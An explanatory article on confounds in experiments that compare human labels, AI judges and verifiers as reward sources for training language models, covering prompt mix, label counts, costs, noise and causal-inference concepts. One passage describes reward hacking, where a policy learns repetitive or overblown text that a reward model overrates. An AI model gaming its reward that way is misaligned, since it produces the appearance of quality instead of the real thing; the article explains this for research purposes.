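# Confounds in experiments that compare human, AI-judge and verifier rewards

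## What is compared when the source of reward is changed

Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text so that it learns to continue text. They then train it again to answer questions and solve problems. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a set of prompts, each answer receives a score called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model being trained is called the policy.

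The reward can come from people, an AI judge or a verifier. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people read the answers and choose the ones they prefer, and the model is trained on their judgments. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another language model, called an AI judge, replaces the people. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program called a verifier gives the reward, which is possible where a computer can check the answer, as in arithmetic or programming.

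To find out which source of reward produces the better model, developers can train one copy of a model on each source and compare the results. Each run, or group of runs, is an arm of the experiment. But a team that replaces human labels with an AI judge often changes other things too. The AI arm may also get more labels, different prompts, or a labeler that knows more than the people did, and a model closely related to the judge may grade the finished models. If the AI arm does better, any of these differences could be the reason, as could the change of source itself.

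### One experiment from prompts to result

Suppose a team wants to know whether an AI judge could replace its human labelers, and also has a verifier for some of its prompts. Every arm of its experiment starts from the same model, which has already been trained to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT).

The team begins by choosing prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook (Lambert, 2026), gives the amount of data used for two models. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for RLHF, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to learn what people prefer and 31,000 for reinforcement learning, and did not document whether the two sets overlapped. For Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, the Allen Institute for AI used about a million preference pairs (two answers to one prompt, with a label for the better one) and then about 10,000 prompts with verifiable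 rewards. The gains from those two Tülu stages do not show whether preferences or verifiers work better, because the stages differ in the kind and number of their prompts, and the verifier stage starts from a model that the preference stage has already improved.

Next the team samples answers, usually two or more per prompt, from the policy or from other models. The answers are then labeled, and this is the step where human, AI-judge and verifier rewards differ. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey with the same title as Lambert's book, give an example from PRISM. In this dataset, 1,500 people from 75 countries judged the answers of 21 models. The prompt is a question about who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source.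 The label marks the Ramaphosa answer as the preferred one.

A human labeler sees the prompt, both answers and some written instructions, and can also use what they already know or choose to look up. The labeler returns a choice without a reason. They may have known the right name, liked the full sentence, or liked the advice to check.

An AI judge receives the same text, along with a prompt that describes what to look for. It picks one of the two answers or gives each a numerical score. Its knowledge comes from its training, so a judge trained on old enough data could pick Zuma.

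A verifier takes one answer at a time, compares it with a stored reference answer, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the reference answer is Ramaphosa, a reply that names Zuma gets 0. The bare surname "Ramaphosa" would get 1, and so would a rude paragraph that contained it. For code, the verifier runs tests instead. A verifier can't score replies to one of Lambert's sample prompts, from somebody who is panicking about a presentation the next day, because there is no reference answer to match or test to run.

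### From labels to a trained policy

During reinforcement learning, the policy generates far more answers than people could read. The team therefore trains a reward model to score them in place of the labelers. This model is usually a copy of the SFT model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. The AI arm can also use a reward model, or the algorithm can query the judge directly for each new answer. A verifier is normally fast enough to query directly, so its arm has no reward model.

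The standard way to fit a reward model to preference pairs rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer that the labeler preferred, $y_l$ the one the labeler rejected, and $r$ the score. The left-hand side is the probability that a labeler prefers $y_w$. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that equal scores give a probability of one half and a lead of 2 points gives 0.88. Fitting means choosing the scores that make the observed labels as probable as possible, or, put as a loss to minimize over $n$ pairs:

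$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

The index $i$ runs over the pairs. A pair that the reward model ranks correctly by a margin of 2 points adds 0.13 to the sum, and a pair it ranks incorrectly by the same margin adds 2.13.

The loss for a reward model fitted to pairs of answers depends only on the differences between their scores. Adding 5 to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so there is no fixed score at which an answer counts as good. When both answers in a pair are wrong, one is still labelled as better. A verifier would give both of them 0, and if the policy gets every answer to a prompt wrong, it learns nothing from those zeros. According to Liu and colleagues, the main statistical difficulty with human preferences is estimating a hidden score from noisy comparisons, while with a verifier it is finding the rare answers that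 earn any reward. An arm with a verifier therefore differs from an arm with human labels in the learning problem as well as in the labels.

With a reward in hand, the algorithm trains the policy toward this objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

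The objective is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. The policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to every possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, $\rho$ is the distribution from which the prompts come, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. The reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually the SFT model from which training began. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the policy and reference agree and grows as the policy favors answers that the reference would rarely give. The positive number $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. Lambert describes much research on RLHF as a study of how best to use a "KL budget", the distance from the starting model that a team will allow.

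The effect of a given $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards, which can differ between arms. The policy that maximizes the objective multiplies the reference model's odds between two answers by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the gap between their rewards. Suppose that human labelers pick the better of two answers 73% of the time. The Bradley-Terry fit then gives a gap of about 1, the logarithm of 73/27. If an AI judge picks the same answer 95% of the time, the gap is about 2.9. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the better answer by about 7 in the human arm and by 361 in the AI arm, even though both labelers agree on which answer is better and the team used the same settings in both arms.

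Training produces a series of saved copies of the policy, called checkpoints, and researchers have to pick one, which is not always the last. A reward model only approximates what people want, and Liu and colleagues explain how optimization pushes the policy toward answers that the reward model overrates, including kinds of answer that were rare or absent among the labeled ones. The policy can then produce repetitive, long-winded or overblown text that gets a high score. This is a case of reward hacking, in which the reward rises without the quality it was meant to measure. If a team stops one arm early because people looked at the output, but runs another until its reward levels off, the arms differ in a way that has nothing to do with the labels.

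Finally, the team evaluates the finished policies by giving them the same new prompts and having an evaluator pick the better answer to each. A policy's win rate is the share of these choices that go to its answers. Human judgment is still the gold standard, meaning that studies treat it as the truth, but human evaluators are expensive, and many benchmarks now use AI judges for part or all of the work. An AI judge can therefore provide the reward for one arm of an experiment and also evaluate every arm.

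### Confounds

A confound is something other than the reward source that differs between arms and affects the outcome. Miguel Hernán and James Robins's textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) gives an example with twenty imaginary patients, in which heart transplants make no difference to survival but look harmful because doctors gave the hearts mostly to the sickest patients. Seven of the thirteen patients who received a transplant died (54%), against three of the seven who did not (43%). But 69% of the transplant group were in critical condition, against 43% of the others. Among critical patients, two thirds died whether or not they had a transplant, and among the rest, a quarter died either way. This kind of imbalance can also hide a real benefit.

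Not every difference between the groups biases the comparison. In the textbook's example, certain genes determine which patients match a donor heart, so they differ between the groups, but they do not predict death and the analyst can ignore them. Similarly, in a language-model experiment, if the human labelers worked in March and the AI judge ran in April, the difference in dates matters only if something relevant changed in between.

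Medical trials usually address confounding by assigning treatments at random, which makes the groups alike on average in everything that predicts the outcome, measured or not. In an experiment on reward sources, a team can split its prompts at random between arms, which makes the prompts comparable. It can't do the same with things it fixes once for a whole arm, such as the judge model, the labeling instructions or the value of $\beta$. If an arm has only one judge, the experiment can't separate the effect of using a judge from the effect of using that particular judge.

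### "Human labels" and "AI judge" as compound treatments

Epidemiologists call an intervention of this kind a compound treatment. Hernán and Tyler VanderWeele, in *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* (2011), use the term for a treatment that can be carried out in many ways. Their example is preventing obesity, which could be done through diet, exercise or surgery, with different consequences for the heart.

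A reward source combines several variables. "Human labels" may come from a crowd worker with a paragraph of instructions or from a physician with a long manual and an hour for each case. "An AI judge" may be any of dozens of models, given any of many possible prompts. A team that swaps one for the other changes the labeler, and usually also the instructions, the information available while judging, the noise in the labels and the price of each label. The difference in information is easy to overlook. For example, a verifier has the reference answer, but the AI judge it is compared with may not. If the verifier arm wins, the reason may be the reference answer, which the team could also have shown to the judge.

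Randomization does not solve this problem. Hernán and Robins imagine two randomized trials of an operation, with identical populations and the same written protocol, which does not specify which surgeons operate on which patients. In one trial, the experienced surgeons take the high-risk patients and almost nobody dies. In the other, patients are assigned to surgeons without regard to risk or experience, and many die. Neither trial is biased, but they tested different versions of a treatment under the same name. Two laboratories that both compare "human feedback" with "AI feedback" can disagree for the same reason, for example because one sent its hard prompts to specialists and the other sent them to whoever was available.

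In *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, VanderWeele and Hernán (2011) write $Y(a, k^a)$ for the outcome under treatment $a$ carried out in version $k^a$, such as surgery by surgeon 3. One can then compare a particular version of one treatment with a particular version of another, or compare the treatments overall, with the versions mixed as they were in the study. A randomized trial estimates the overall comparison correctly even if nobody recorded the versions. But a finding that treatment beats control on average applies to the way the study assigned versions, and some version of the control that few people received could still beat every version of the treatment. For example, an AI judge may be a better source of reward than crowd workers but a worse one than experts.

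Hernán and Robins say a treatment is defined well enough when experts expect none of the remaining vagueness to matter, though later evidence may show that the experts were wrong. A study of exercise, for example, has to specify how long and how hard people run, but not whether they circle the park clockwise. Requiring full precision could rule out any conclusion about reward sources, since no two labelers are identical. But the judge's model, prompt and access to reference answers clearly need to be specified.

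### Two questions that need different experiments

Whether a difference between arms is a confound depends on the experiment's purpose. The French statisticians Daniel Schwartz and Joseph Lellouch made this point about clinical trials in 1967, and Merrick Zwarenstein retells their main example in *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials*. A drug may make tumors more sensitive to radiotherapy, but patients have to take it for 30 days before the radiation starts. If the aim is to learn whether the drug sensitizes tumors, the control patients should also wait 30 days, so that the drug is the only difference. If the aim is to choose a treatment, the control patients should have radiotherapy at once, as they would in practice, and the delay counts as a disadvantage of the drug. Schwartz and Lellouch called the first design explanatory and the second pragmatic.

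Researchers comparing reward sources can ask either of two questions. The labels-only question is what changes when one source's labels replace another's while the prompts, answer pairs, number of labels, training and evaluator stay the same. The as-used question is which source gives the better model when a developer uses each as they would in practice, at its actual price and scale.

Giving each arm the same budget makes the comparison fair for the as-used question but not for the labels-only question. Suppose, with invented prices, that a human label costs $1 and an AI label 2 cents, and that a team spends $2,000 on each arm. It buys 2,000 human labels and 100,000 AI labels, trains a policy on each set, and finds that the AI arm wins 60% of the comparisons. This result can't answer the labels-only question, because having fifty times as many labels might have produced the win even if each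 AI label was worse. The comparison is fair for the as-used question because the low price is one of the reasons to use an AI judge, and limiting the judge to 2,000 labels would remove that advantage.

An experiment with a third arm can answer both questions. According to *The differences and overlaps between explanatory and pragmatic controlled trials*, an article in the James Lind Library, a two-arm trial cannot answer both of Schwartz and Lellouch's questions about the drug, but a three-arm trial can, because it includes radiotherapy with and without the delay. Here, the model in the extra arm would be trained on 2,000 AI labels. If it won only 45% of its comparisons with the human arm, the result would show that, for this judge and these labelers, people gave better labels but the AI judge was better value for money.

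The choice of prompts also depends on the question. An explanatory trial may pick the patients most likely to reveal a difference, and a labels-only study can likewise use only mathematics problems that people, AI judges and verifiers can all grade. A pragmatic trial has to include the kind of patients its conclusions will apply to. An as-used study of a general assistant therefore has to include the requests people actually send, many of which have no answer that a verifier could check. The answer to the as-used question also depends on prices. If AI labels cost 50 cents in the example, the same $2,000 would buy 4,000 of them, and the team would have to run the experiment again to know which source to choose.

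## Different prompts and different answers

Teams that compare a verifier with human labels usually get the prompts for each from different places. The verifier's prompts are mostly mathematics and programming. Human labels are expensive, so many teams reuse published sets, each collected from a particular product at a particular time. HH-RLHF, for example, contains conversations with an Anthropic assistant from 2022, and the Chatbot Arena sets contain votes from people who compared two models' answers on a public website. AI labels are cheap, so sets built on them tend to be newer, with prompts pooled from several earlier collections and answers from stronger models.

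Developers' training pipelines have the same division. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report for an open language model, describes two branches of reinforcement learning. In one, every prompt has its own verifier. In the other, which covers tasks that no program can check, a reward model compares each answer with a fixed reference answer. Comparing the two branches would raise the same problem as comparing the two stages of Tülu 3.

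The prompts and the answers being labeled are separate confounds. The prompts determine which tasks the policy trains on. The answers limit what it can learn from a label, since the preferred answer in a pair from two weak models may still be poor. Two laboratories using the same 10,000 prompts could still get different results if one collected its answers from a 2022 model and the other from a 2025 model.

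### Equal sources with unequal averages

Suppose that human labels and an AI judge are equally good: training on either adds 10 points to a policy's score on mathematics and 2 points to its score on chat. The team trains and tests the AI arm on a set of prompts that is 80% mathematics, and the human arm on one that is 20% mathematics. The average gains are:

$$\text{AI arm: } 0.8\times 10 + 0.2\times 2 = 8.4 \qquad \text{Human arm: } 0.2\times 10 + 0.8\times 2 = 3.6$$

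The AI judge looks more than twice as good. The mix of prompts can even reverse a real difference. If human labels added 11 and 3 points, one more than the judge on each kind of prompt, the human arm would average 4.6 points and still look worse.

To correct this, the team can report the mathematics and chat results separately and average them with the same weights in both arms. If mathematics gets weight $w$, each arm averages $10w + 2(1-w)$, which is 6 points when $w = 0.5$. Testing both policies on one common set of prompts has the same effect.

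Reweighting corrects the test but not the difference in training. The example assumes that an arm gains 10 points on mathematics regardless of how much mathematics it trained on. If the human arm gained only 6 because just a fifth of its training prompts were mathematics, the averages at equal weights would be 6 for the AI arm and 4 for the human arm. The team would have to train both arms on the same prompts to remove that gap.

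The categories also have to be narrow enough to separate school arithmetic from olympiad problems, which both count as mathematics. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares preference datasets after using a model to annotate every sample with its task category, difficulty, and prompt and answer quality. With similar annotations, a team could see how the data in its experimental arms differ before training.

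### Changing the prompts and the reward one at a time

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the training prompts matter. Every run started from the same 4-billion-parameter model and used 5,000 prompts and the same reinforcement-learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). The prompts were competition mathematics, web questions on mostly scientific subjects, or chat requests. The reward came either from a verifier with a reference answer or from a reward model that scored the whole answer without a reference.

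The table gives scores on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and on AlpacaEval 2. In AlpacaEval 2, an AI judge picks the better of two answers to an open-ended request, and the win rate is adjusted for length. Before training, the model scored 71.6 on MATH500 and 4.3 on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 |
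| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 54.0 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

The usual comparison, between the first row and the last, would put the reward model 31.3 points ahead on AlpacaEval. Changing only the reward, on mathematics prompts, adds 4.4 of those points. The other 26.9 come from keeping the reward model and changing the prompts from mathematics to chat. On MATH500 the first and last rows differ by 0.6 points, or three problems, so a team that tested only mathematics would have found almost no difference.

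The size of the reward's effect depends on the prompts, so the gap cannot be divided into a seventh caused by the reward and the rest caused by the prompts. On the web questions, the same change of reward added 12.7 points. Yin and colleagues explain that the reward matters more when good answers can differ in more than the final result. Completing the comparison would require a run with a verifier on chat prompts, which is impossible without reference answers.

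### Rankings of whole preference datasets

Comparisons of human and AI labels often rank published datasets against each other. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the same starting model, Tülu 2 13B, on each of 14 preference datasets and averaged each trained model's scores over six benchmark categories. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The starting model scored 56.8. The table shows seven of the datasets. Its last column comes from a second experiment, in which the researchers cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs.

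| Dataset | Labels | Pairs | Average score | Score after cutting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Human | 158,530 | 58.1 | 57.8 |
| HelpSteer | Human | 9,270 | 58.0 | |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | Human | 34,269 | 51.5 | |
| AlpacaFarm, human | Human | 9,686 | 56.2 | |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 | AI | 19,465 | 56.9 | |
| Nectar | AI | 180,099 | 59.2 | 58.4 |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 60,908 | 61.0 | 61.0 |

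UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled, did best, and it still beat HH-RLHF when the two datasets were the same size. Ivison and colleagues matched the starting model, the algorithm, the benchmarks and, for a few datasets, the number of pairs. They did not match the prompts or the models that wrote the answers, so the ranking can't show that GPT-4 labels better than people do. Scores for AlpacaFarm's human-labeled and AI-labeled sets differ by only 0.7 points, and the AI-labeled set is twice as large.

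The human datasets also differ by as much as 6.6 points, more than twice the gap between the best human set and UltraFeedback. Most of this difference comes from safety. Training on the 2024 Chatbot Arena votes lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1, while training on HH-RLHF, also labeled by people, raised it to 93.1. Without the drop in safety, the Chatbot Arena average would have been 57.2. The researchers suspect that Chatbot Arena voters tend to prefer more toxic answers.

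PRM800K, which is listed as a human dataset, hardly tests human labels. It contains solutions to mathematics problems in which people marked the individual steps. To turn it into preference pairs, Ivison and colleagues took problems with one right and one wrong result and preferred the solution with the right result, so a verifier could have produced the same pairs.

They then split UltraFeedback to test the effects of prompts and answers separately. Training on answers from the strongest, middle and weakest models, with 10,000 prompts each, gave average scores of 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5. The source of the prompts mattered more, at least for particular skills. Training on about 20,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of users' ChatGPT conversations, gave a safety score of 87.5, compared with 91.3 for a similar number from Flan V2, a collection of standard language tasks.

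*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds instead that the result depends mainly on the quality of the preferred answer and less on the quality of the rejected one. Part of the disagreement may arise because Ivison and colleagues always took the highest-scoring answer in a group as the preferred one, which could narrow the difference between strong and weak models. Until the disagreement is resolved, a team comparing labelers can't assume that different answers are harmless.

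An arm with a reward model also has a second set of prompts, on which the policy is trained after labeling ends. Ivison and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model with prompts from the training split of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and raised accuracy on the test split from 46% to 62%. With UltraFeedback prompts, the same reward model reached 58%. A smaller reward model trained only on UltraFeedback did worse when the policy's prompts came from any other source. Changing the policy's prompts can therefore help one arm and hurt another.

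### Human step labels against automatic answer checks

People and a verifier can judge the same solutions to mathematics problems. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used this to compare reward models at OpenAI, but did not train a policy with them. A model based on GPT-4 wrote step-by-step solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. One reward model was trained with process supervision, using labels from people who marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. These labels form the PRM800K dataset, which has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. The other reward model was trained with outcome supervision, using an automatic check of the final answer.

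Lightman and colleagues tested each reward model by having it choose the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 new problems. The model trained on human step labels chose a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, and the model trained on answer checks did so for 72.4%. The most common answer among the 1,860 solutions was right for 69.6%.

The two reward models learned from different solutions. Because people's time was expensive, the researchers mostly showed them wrong-answer solutions that the current reward model rated highly. Only 14% of the solutions people labeled ended in the right answer. The answer-check model was trained on 100 randomly drawn solutions per problem, a set about ten times larger than the human-labeled one and with no overlap. Training the answer-check model on the human-labeled solutions would have been no fairer, because most of them would have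 been labeled "wrong". The researchers tried mixing those solutions with random ones and saw no improvement.

They therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large reward model, already trained on the human labels, took the place of the labelers. The new reward models started from models that had used roughly 200 times less computing power in their first training. For each problem the researchers sampled between 1 and 200 solutions, and they labeled the same solutions in three ways:

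- The large model marked each step as right or wrong, up to the first mistake.
- The large model gave one verdict per solution, "correct" only if it accepted every step.
- A program checked the final answer.

A step counted as wrong if the large model gave a negative label a probability above 20%. The researchers set this threshold low because the model favored positive labels slightly too much. They repeated the training with three random seeds and had each reward model choose among 500 solutions.

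Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size. With 200 solutions per problem, the large model's single verdicts came second and the answer check last. The same labeler produced the step labels and the single verdicts, so the gap between them measures the value of knowing where a mistake is. The single verdicts and the answer check provided equally detailed labels for the same prompts and answers, so comparing them shows how an AI judge differs from a verifier. The judge's labels gave better results even though the test counted right final answers. Lightman and colleagues explain that the answer check also approves solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and add that MATH may exaggerate this weakness.

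The drawback of this control was that no person labeled anything in the second experiment. The large model had learned from people, but its mistakes may differ from theirs, so the experiment is stronger evidence for step labels than for human labels.

A further test measured the effect of choosing which solutions to label. A small reward model scored 1,000 solutions per problem, and the researchers picked the most convincing ones, reserving 80% of the selection for wrong answers. They estimated that this made each label as useful as about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions. The selection favored the human arm of the large experiment. If the same rate held there, the 75,000 solutions that people labeled were equivalent to about 195,000 random ones, still far fewer than the answer-check arm had.

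The number of labels may also explain why Jonathan Uesato and colleagues found in 2022 that step labels and answer checks led to similar accuracy on school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues point out that, in their small experiment, training on a few solutions with step labels worked about as well as training on many with answer checks, and that step labels gave better results only when there were more of them.

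### What later comparisons found

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared step labels from a verifier, an AI judge and humans. The verifier's labels were indirect, because a model completed the solution eight times from a given step and the step counted as correct if any completion reached the right answer. This method and the AI judge were applied to the same 860,000 solutions, but the human labels came from PRM800K, which has its own problems and answers.

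The reward models were tested in two ways. In the first, the reward model chose one of eight solutions, and the score was how often the chosen solution had the right final answer. In the second, ProcessBench, it had to find the first wrong step in a solution. The ProcessBench score, F1, is high only if the model finds mistakes and doesn't flag mistakes in correct solutions.

| Step labels | Solutions | Best of eight | ProcessBench F1 |
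|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checks, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Answer checks, the team's data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| AI judge, the team's data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The order of the last three rows reverses between the two tests. On ProcessBench, the AI judge beats the answer checks by 6.4 points on identical solutions, which is good evidence about the labels. The 10-point human lead over the judge is weaker evidence, because Lightman and colleagues selected most PRM800K solutions for containing a convincing mistake, and ProcessBench tests the ability to find such mistakes. The first two rows both use answer checks but on different data, and their scores are 11.2 points apart. Changing the data, including its size, can therefore move the score by more than the gap between people and the judge.

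In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked whether the advantage of step labels extends beyond mathematics. They trained the competing reward models from the same starting models. On PRM800K, ordinary scoring models trained on step labels again beat those trained on outcome labels. On questions from 14 fields, including law and health, the two performed about equally. Among reward models that write out an assessment before scoring, those trained on outcome labels did better.

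The new prompts brought other changes. Solutions outside mathematics were often longer, which gives a step-by-step scorer more chances to reject a good solution by mistake. The step labels also came from an AI model instead of people. When Lee and colleagues flipped some of the human labels in PRM800K, the ordinary step-trained model got much worse, so noisy labels could account for part of the lost advantage. A version with human step labels in all 14 fields would separate the two explanations but would be expensive.

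In the large experiment by Lightman and colleagues, the labels also differed in detail depending on their source, since people marked individual steps and a program checked only the final answer. Programs can now label steps too. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes step labels for mathematical proofs from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a model that reads proofs in ordinary language. With such labels, a team could have people and a verifier mark the same steps of the same solutions.

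## Unequal numbers, costs and noise of labels

Even when two arms use the same prompts and answers, one may learn from many more labels than the other, because an AI judge can label far more answers than people can for the same money. A team can equalize the arms by giving each the same number of labels, spending the same money on each, or allowing each the same number of reward queries (requests to score one of the policy's answers) during training.

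When a reward model does the scoring, there can be many more queries than labels. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) fitted a reward model to 10,000 labels. Its full PPO run had 390 steps of 512 answers each, so the reward model gave about 200,000 scores, or about 20 per label. When a verifier or an AI judge scores the answers live, every query is a new judgment.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared two ways of using the same AI judge to train a policy to summarize. One policy learned from a reward model fitted to the judge's labels, and the other from the judge's live ratings on a scale of 1 to 10. Human evaluators preferred the live-judge policy's summaries 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length. The researchers suggest that a reward model copies the judge imperfectly and goes out of date as the policy changes. But the live-judge policy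 also used far more labels for the same number of queries. The reward model learned from at most 92,000 pairs, while a full run of eight passes over about 117,000 posts required more than 900,000 live ratings.

### What $1,000 buys

Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label for a pair of summaries cost about $0.06 and a human label about $0.67. For the AI label, they assumed two calls to the model, with the summaries in opposite orders, because judges tend to favor one position. Each call used 830 input tokens (pieces of words) and 61 output tokens, which they priced at GPT-4's 2023 rates of 3 and 6 cents per thousand tokens. For the human label, they multiplied the 304 words a person had to read by a commercial labeling service's price of about 11 cents per 50 words.

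At these prices, $1,000 buys about 1,490 human labels or 16,700 AI labels, 11 times as many. The estimate leaves out the cost of training the labelers, the higher pay of experts and the work of setting up the judge. It also uses GPT-4's prices, although Google's PaLM 2 did the labeling. Dubois and colleagues give prices of $300 for 1,000 human labels and $12 for 1,000 AI labels, a ratio of 25, so $1,000 would buy about 3,300 human labels or 83,000 AI labels. Both comparisons date from 2023, so a team planning an experiment now would need to use its own prices.

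The choice of what to equalize can change which arm performs best. Suppose a policy needs 100,000 scored answers to finish training, and a live score costs 3 cents while an AI label costs 6 cents because it takes two calls instead of one. Suppose also that a human label is slightly more accurate than an AI label, and that a live score is more accurate than a score from a reward model fitted to only 1,500 pairs.

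| Equal across arms | Human labels | AI labels | Live AI judge | Likely winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 judgments | 1,500 pairs | 1,500 pairs | 1,500 scores | Human labels |
| $1,000 | 1,490 pairs | 16,700 pairs | 33,300 scores | AI labels |
| 100,000 queries | 1,500 pairs | 1,500 pairs | 100,000 scores | Live AI judge |

If each arm gets 1,500 judgments, the live judge's policy barely starts training, and human labels beat the same number of AI labels. If each gets $1,000, the live judge's money runs out a third of the way through training, while the AI labels can be numerous enough to make up for their lower accuracy. If each gets 100,000 queries, the live judge's policy finishes training, at a cost of $3,000. If a report describes the arms only as having "the same budget", readers can't tell which of these comparisons was made.

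### How many noisy labels equal a clean one

The value of a label also depends on its noise. Suppose that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability $\tfrac12 + d$, where $d$ is small because the answers are nearly tied. If each label then flips at random with probability $e$, the probability that a label favors A becomes:

$$(1-e)\left(\tfrac12+d\right)+e\left(\tfrac12-d\right)=\tfrac12+(1-2e)\,d$$

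The flips shrink A's lead from $d$ to $(1-2e)d$. The random variation in the labels hardly changes, since the variance of an average of $n$ labels stays close to $1/(4n)$. To recover $d$, the team has to divide the observed lead by $1-2e$, which multiplies the variance of its estimate by $1/(1-2e)^2$. Matching the precision of clean labels therefore takes this many times as many noisy ones:

$$\frac{n_{\text{noisy}}}{n_{\text{clean}}}\approx\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$$

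When people are almost evenly split between two answers, finding the preferred one takes about 1.6 times as many labels if 10% of them are flipped, 4 times as many if 25% are flipped and 25 times as many if 40% are flipped. At 50%, the labels contain no information. The increase is larger when most people prefer the same answer, because clean labels would then nearly all agree. If 90% of people prefer answer A, flipping 25% of the labels raises the number needed about ninefold.

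The formula also shows how much noise a lower price can offset. At the prices in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, 11 AI labels cost as much as one human label. If the human labels are clean, the AI labels give more precision per dollar as long as fewer than about 35% of them are flipped. With equal numbers of labels, the clean human labels give more precision if any of the AI labels are flipped.

Human labels are also noisy. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, cite noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets, which would raise the number of labels needed by a factor of at least 2.8. In their model, a labeler either judges a pair carefully or picks an answer at random. A random pick is wrong half the time, so if half the labels are careless, a quarter of all labels are wrong. Careful people can also disagree because they want different things from an answer, so the disagreement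 rate between labelers is not the same as $e$. In AlpacaFarm, one person agreed with the majority of three others 66% of the time, but the 34% of labels that differed were not necessarily mistakes.

AlpacaFarm also shows that cheaper labels can be worse value. Dubois and colleagues replaced half of the AI labels for training with coin tosses, which is the same as flipping 25% of all the labels, and this cut the cost from $12 to $6 per 1,000. They had a reason to want noise, but a team that wanted precision would need 4,000 of these labels, at $24, to match 1,000 labels without the coin tosses, at $12.

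### Errors that repeat

All of this assumes that flips are independent. A checker that rejects "0.5" because its reference answer is "1/2" will do so every time, so repeating the check won't correct the error.

AI judges also repeat errors across samples. Lee and colleagues sampled 16 explanations from their judge for each pair of summaries and averaged the verdicts. These averages agreed with human labels 72.8% to 76.2% of the time, depending on how random the sampling was, compared with 78.0% for a single answer without random sampling. Using 4 samples instead of 16 changed agreement by no more than 0.4 percentage points. If the remaining errors had been independent, the extra 12 samples should have removed many of them.

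Adding different judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If the errors of $m$ judges each have variance $s^2$, and those of any two judges have correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average error is:

$$s^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

Adding judges reduces the second term but not the first. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites a finding that nine leading AI judges together amount to about two effective votes. In the formula, this corresponds to a correlation of 0.44, at which even a thousand judges would amount to less than 2.3 effective votes.

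A small systematic error in AI labels can cancel the advantage of having many more of them. Suppose a team wants to estimate how often people prefer the longer of two answers. With $1,000 at the 2023 prices, the standard error would be 1.3 percentage points with human labels and 0.4 with AI labels. But if the AI judge favors longer answers just 1.3 points more often than people do, the AI estimate will typically be further from the truth. In AlpacaFarm, people preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and the AI labelers 64%. People preferred answers that contained lists 69% of the time and the AI labelers 63%.

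### Random and repeated errors in training

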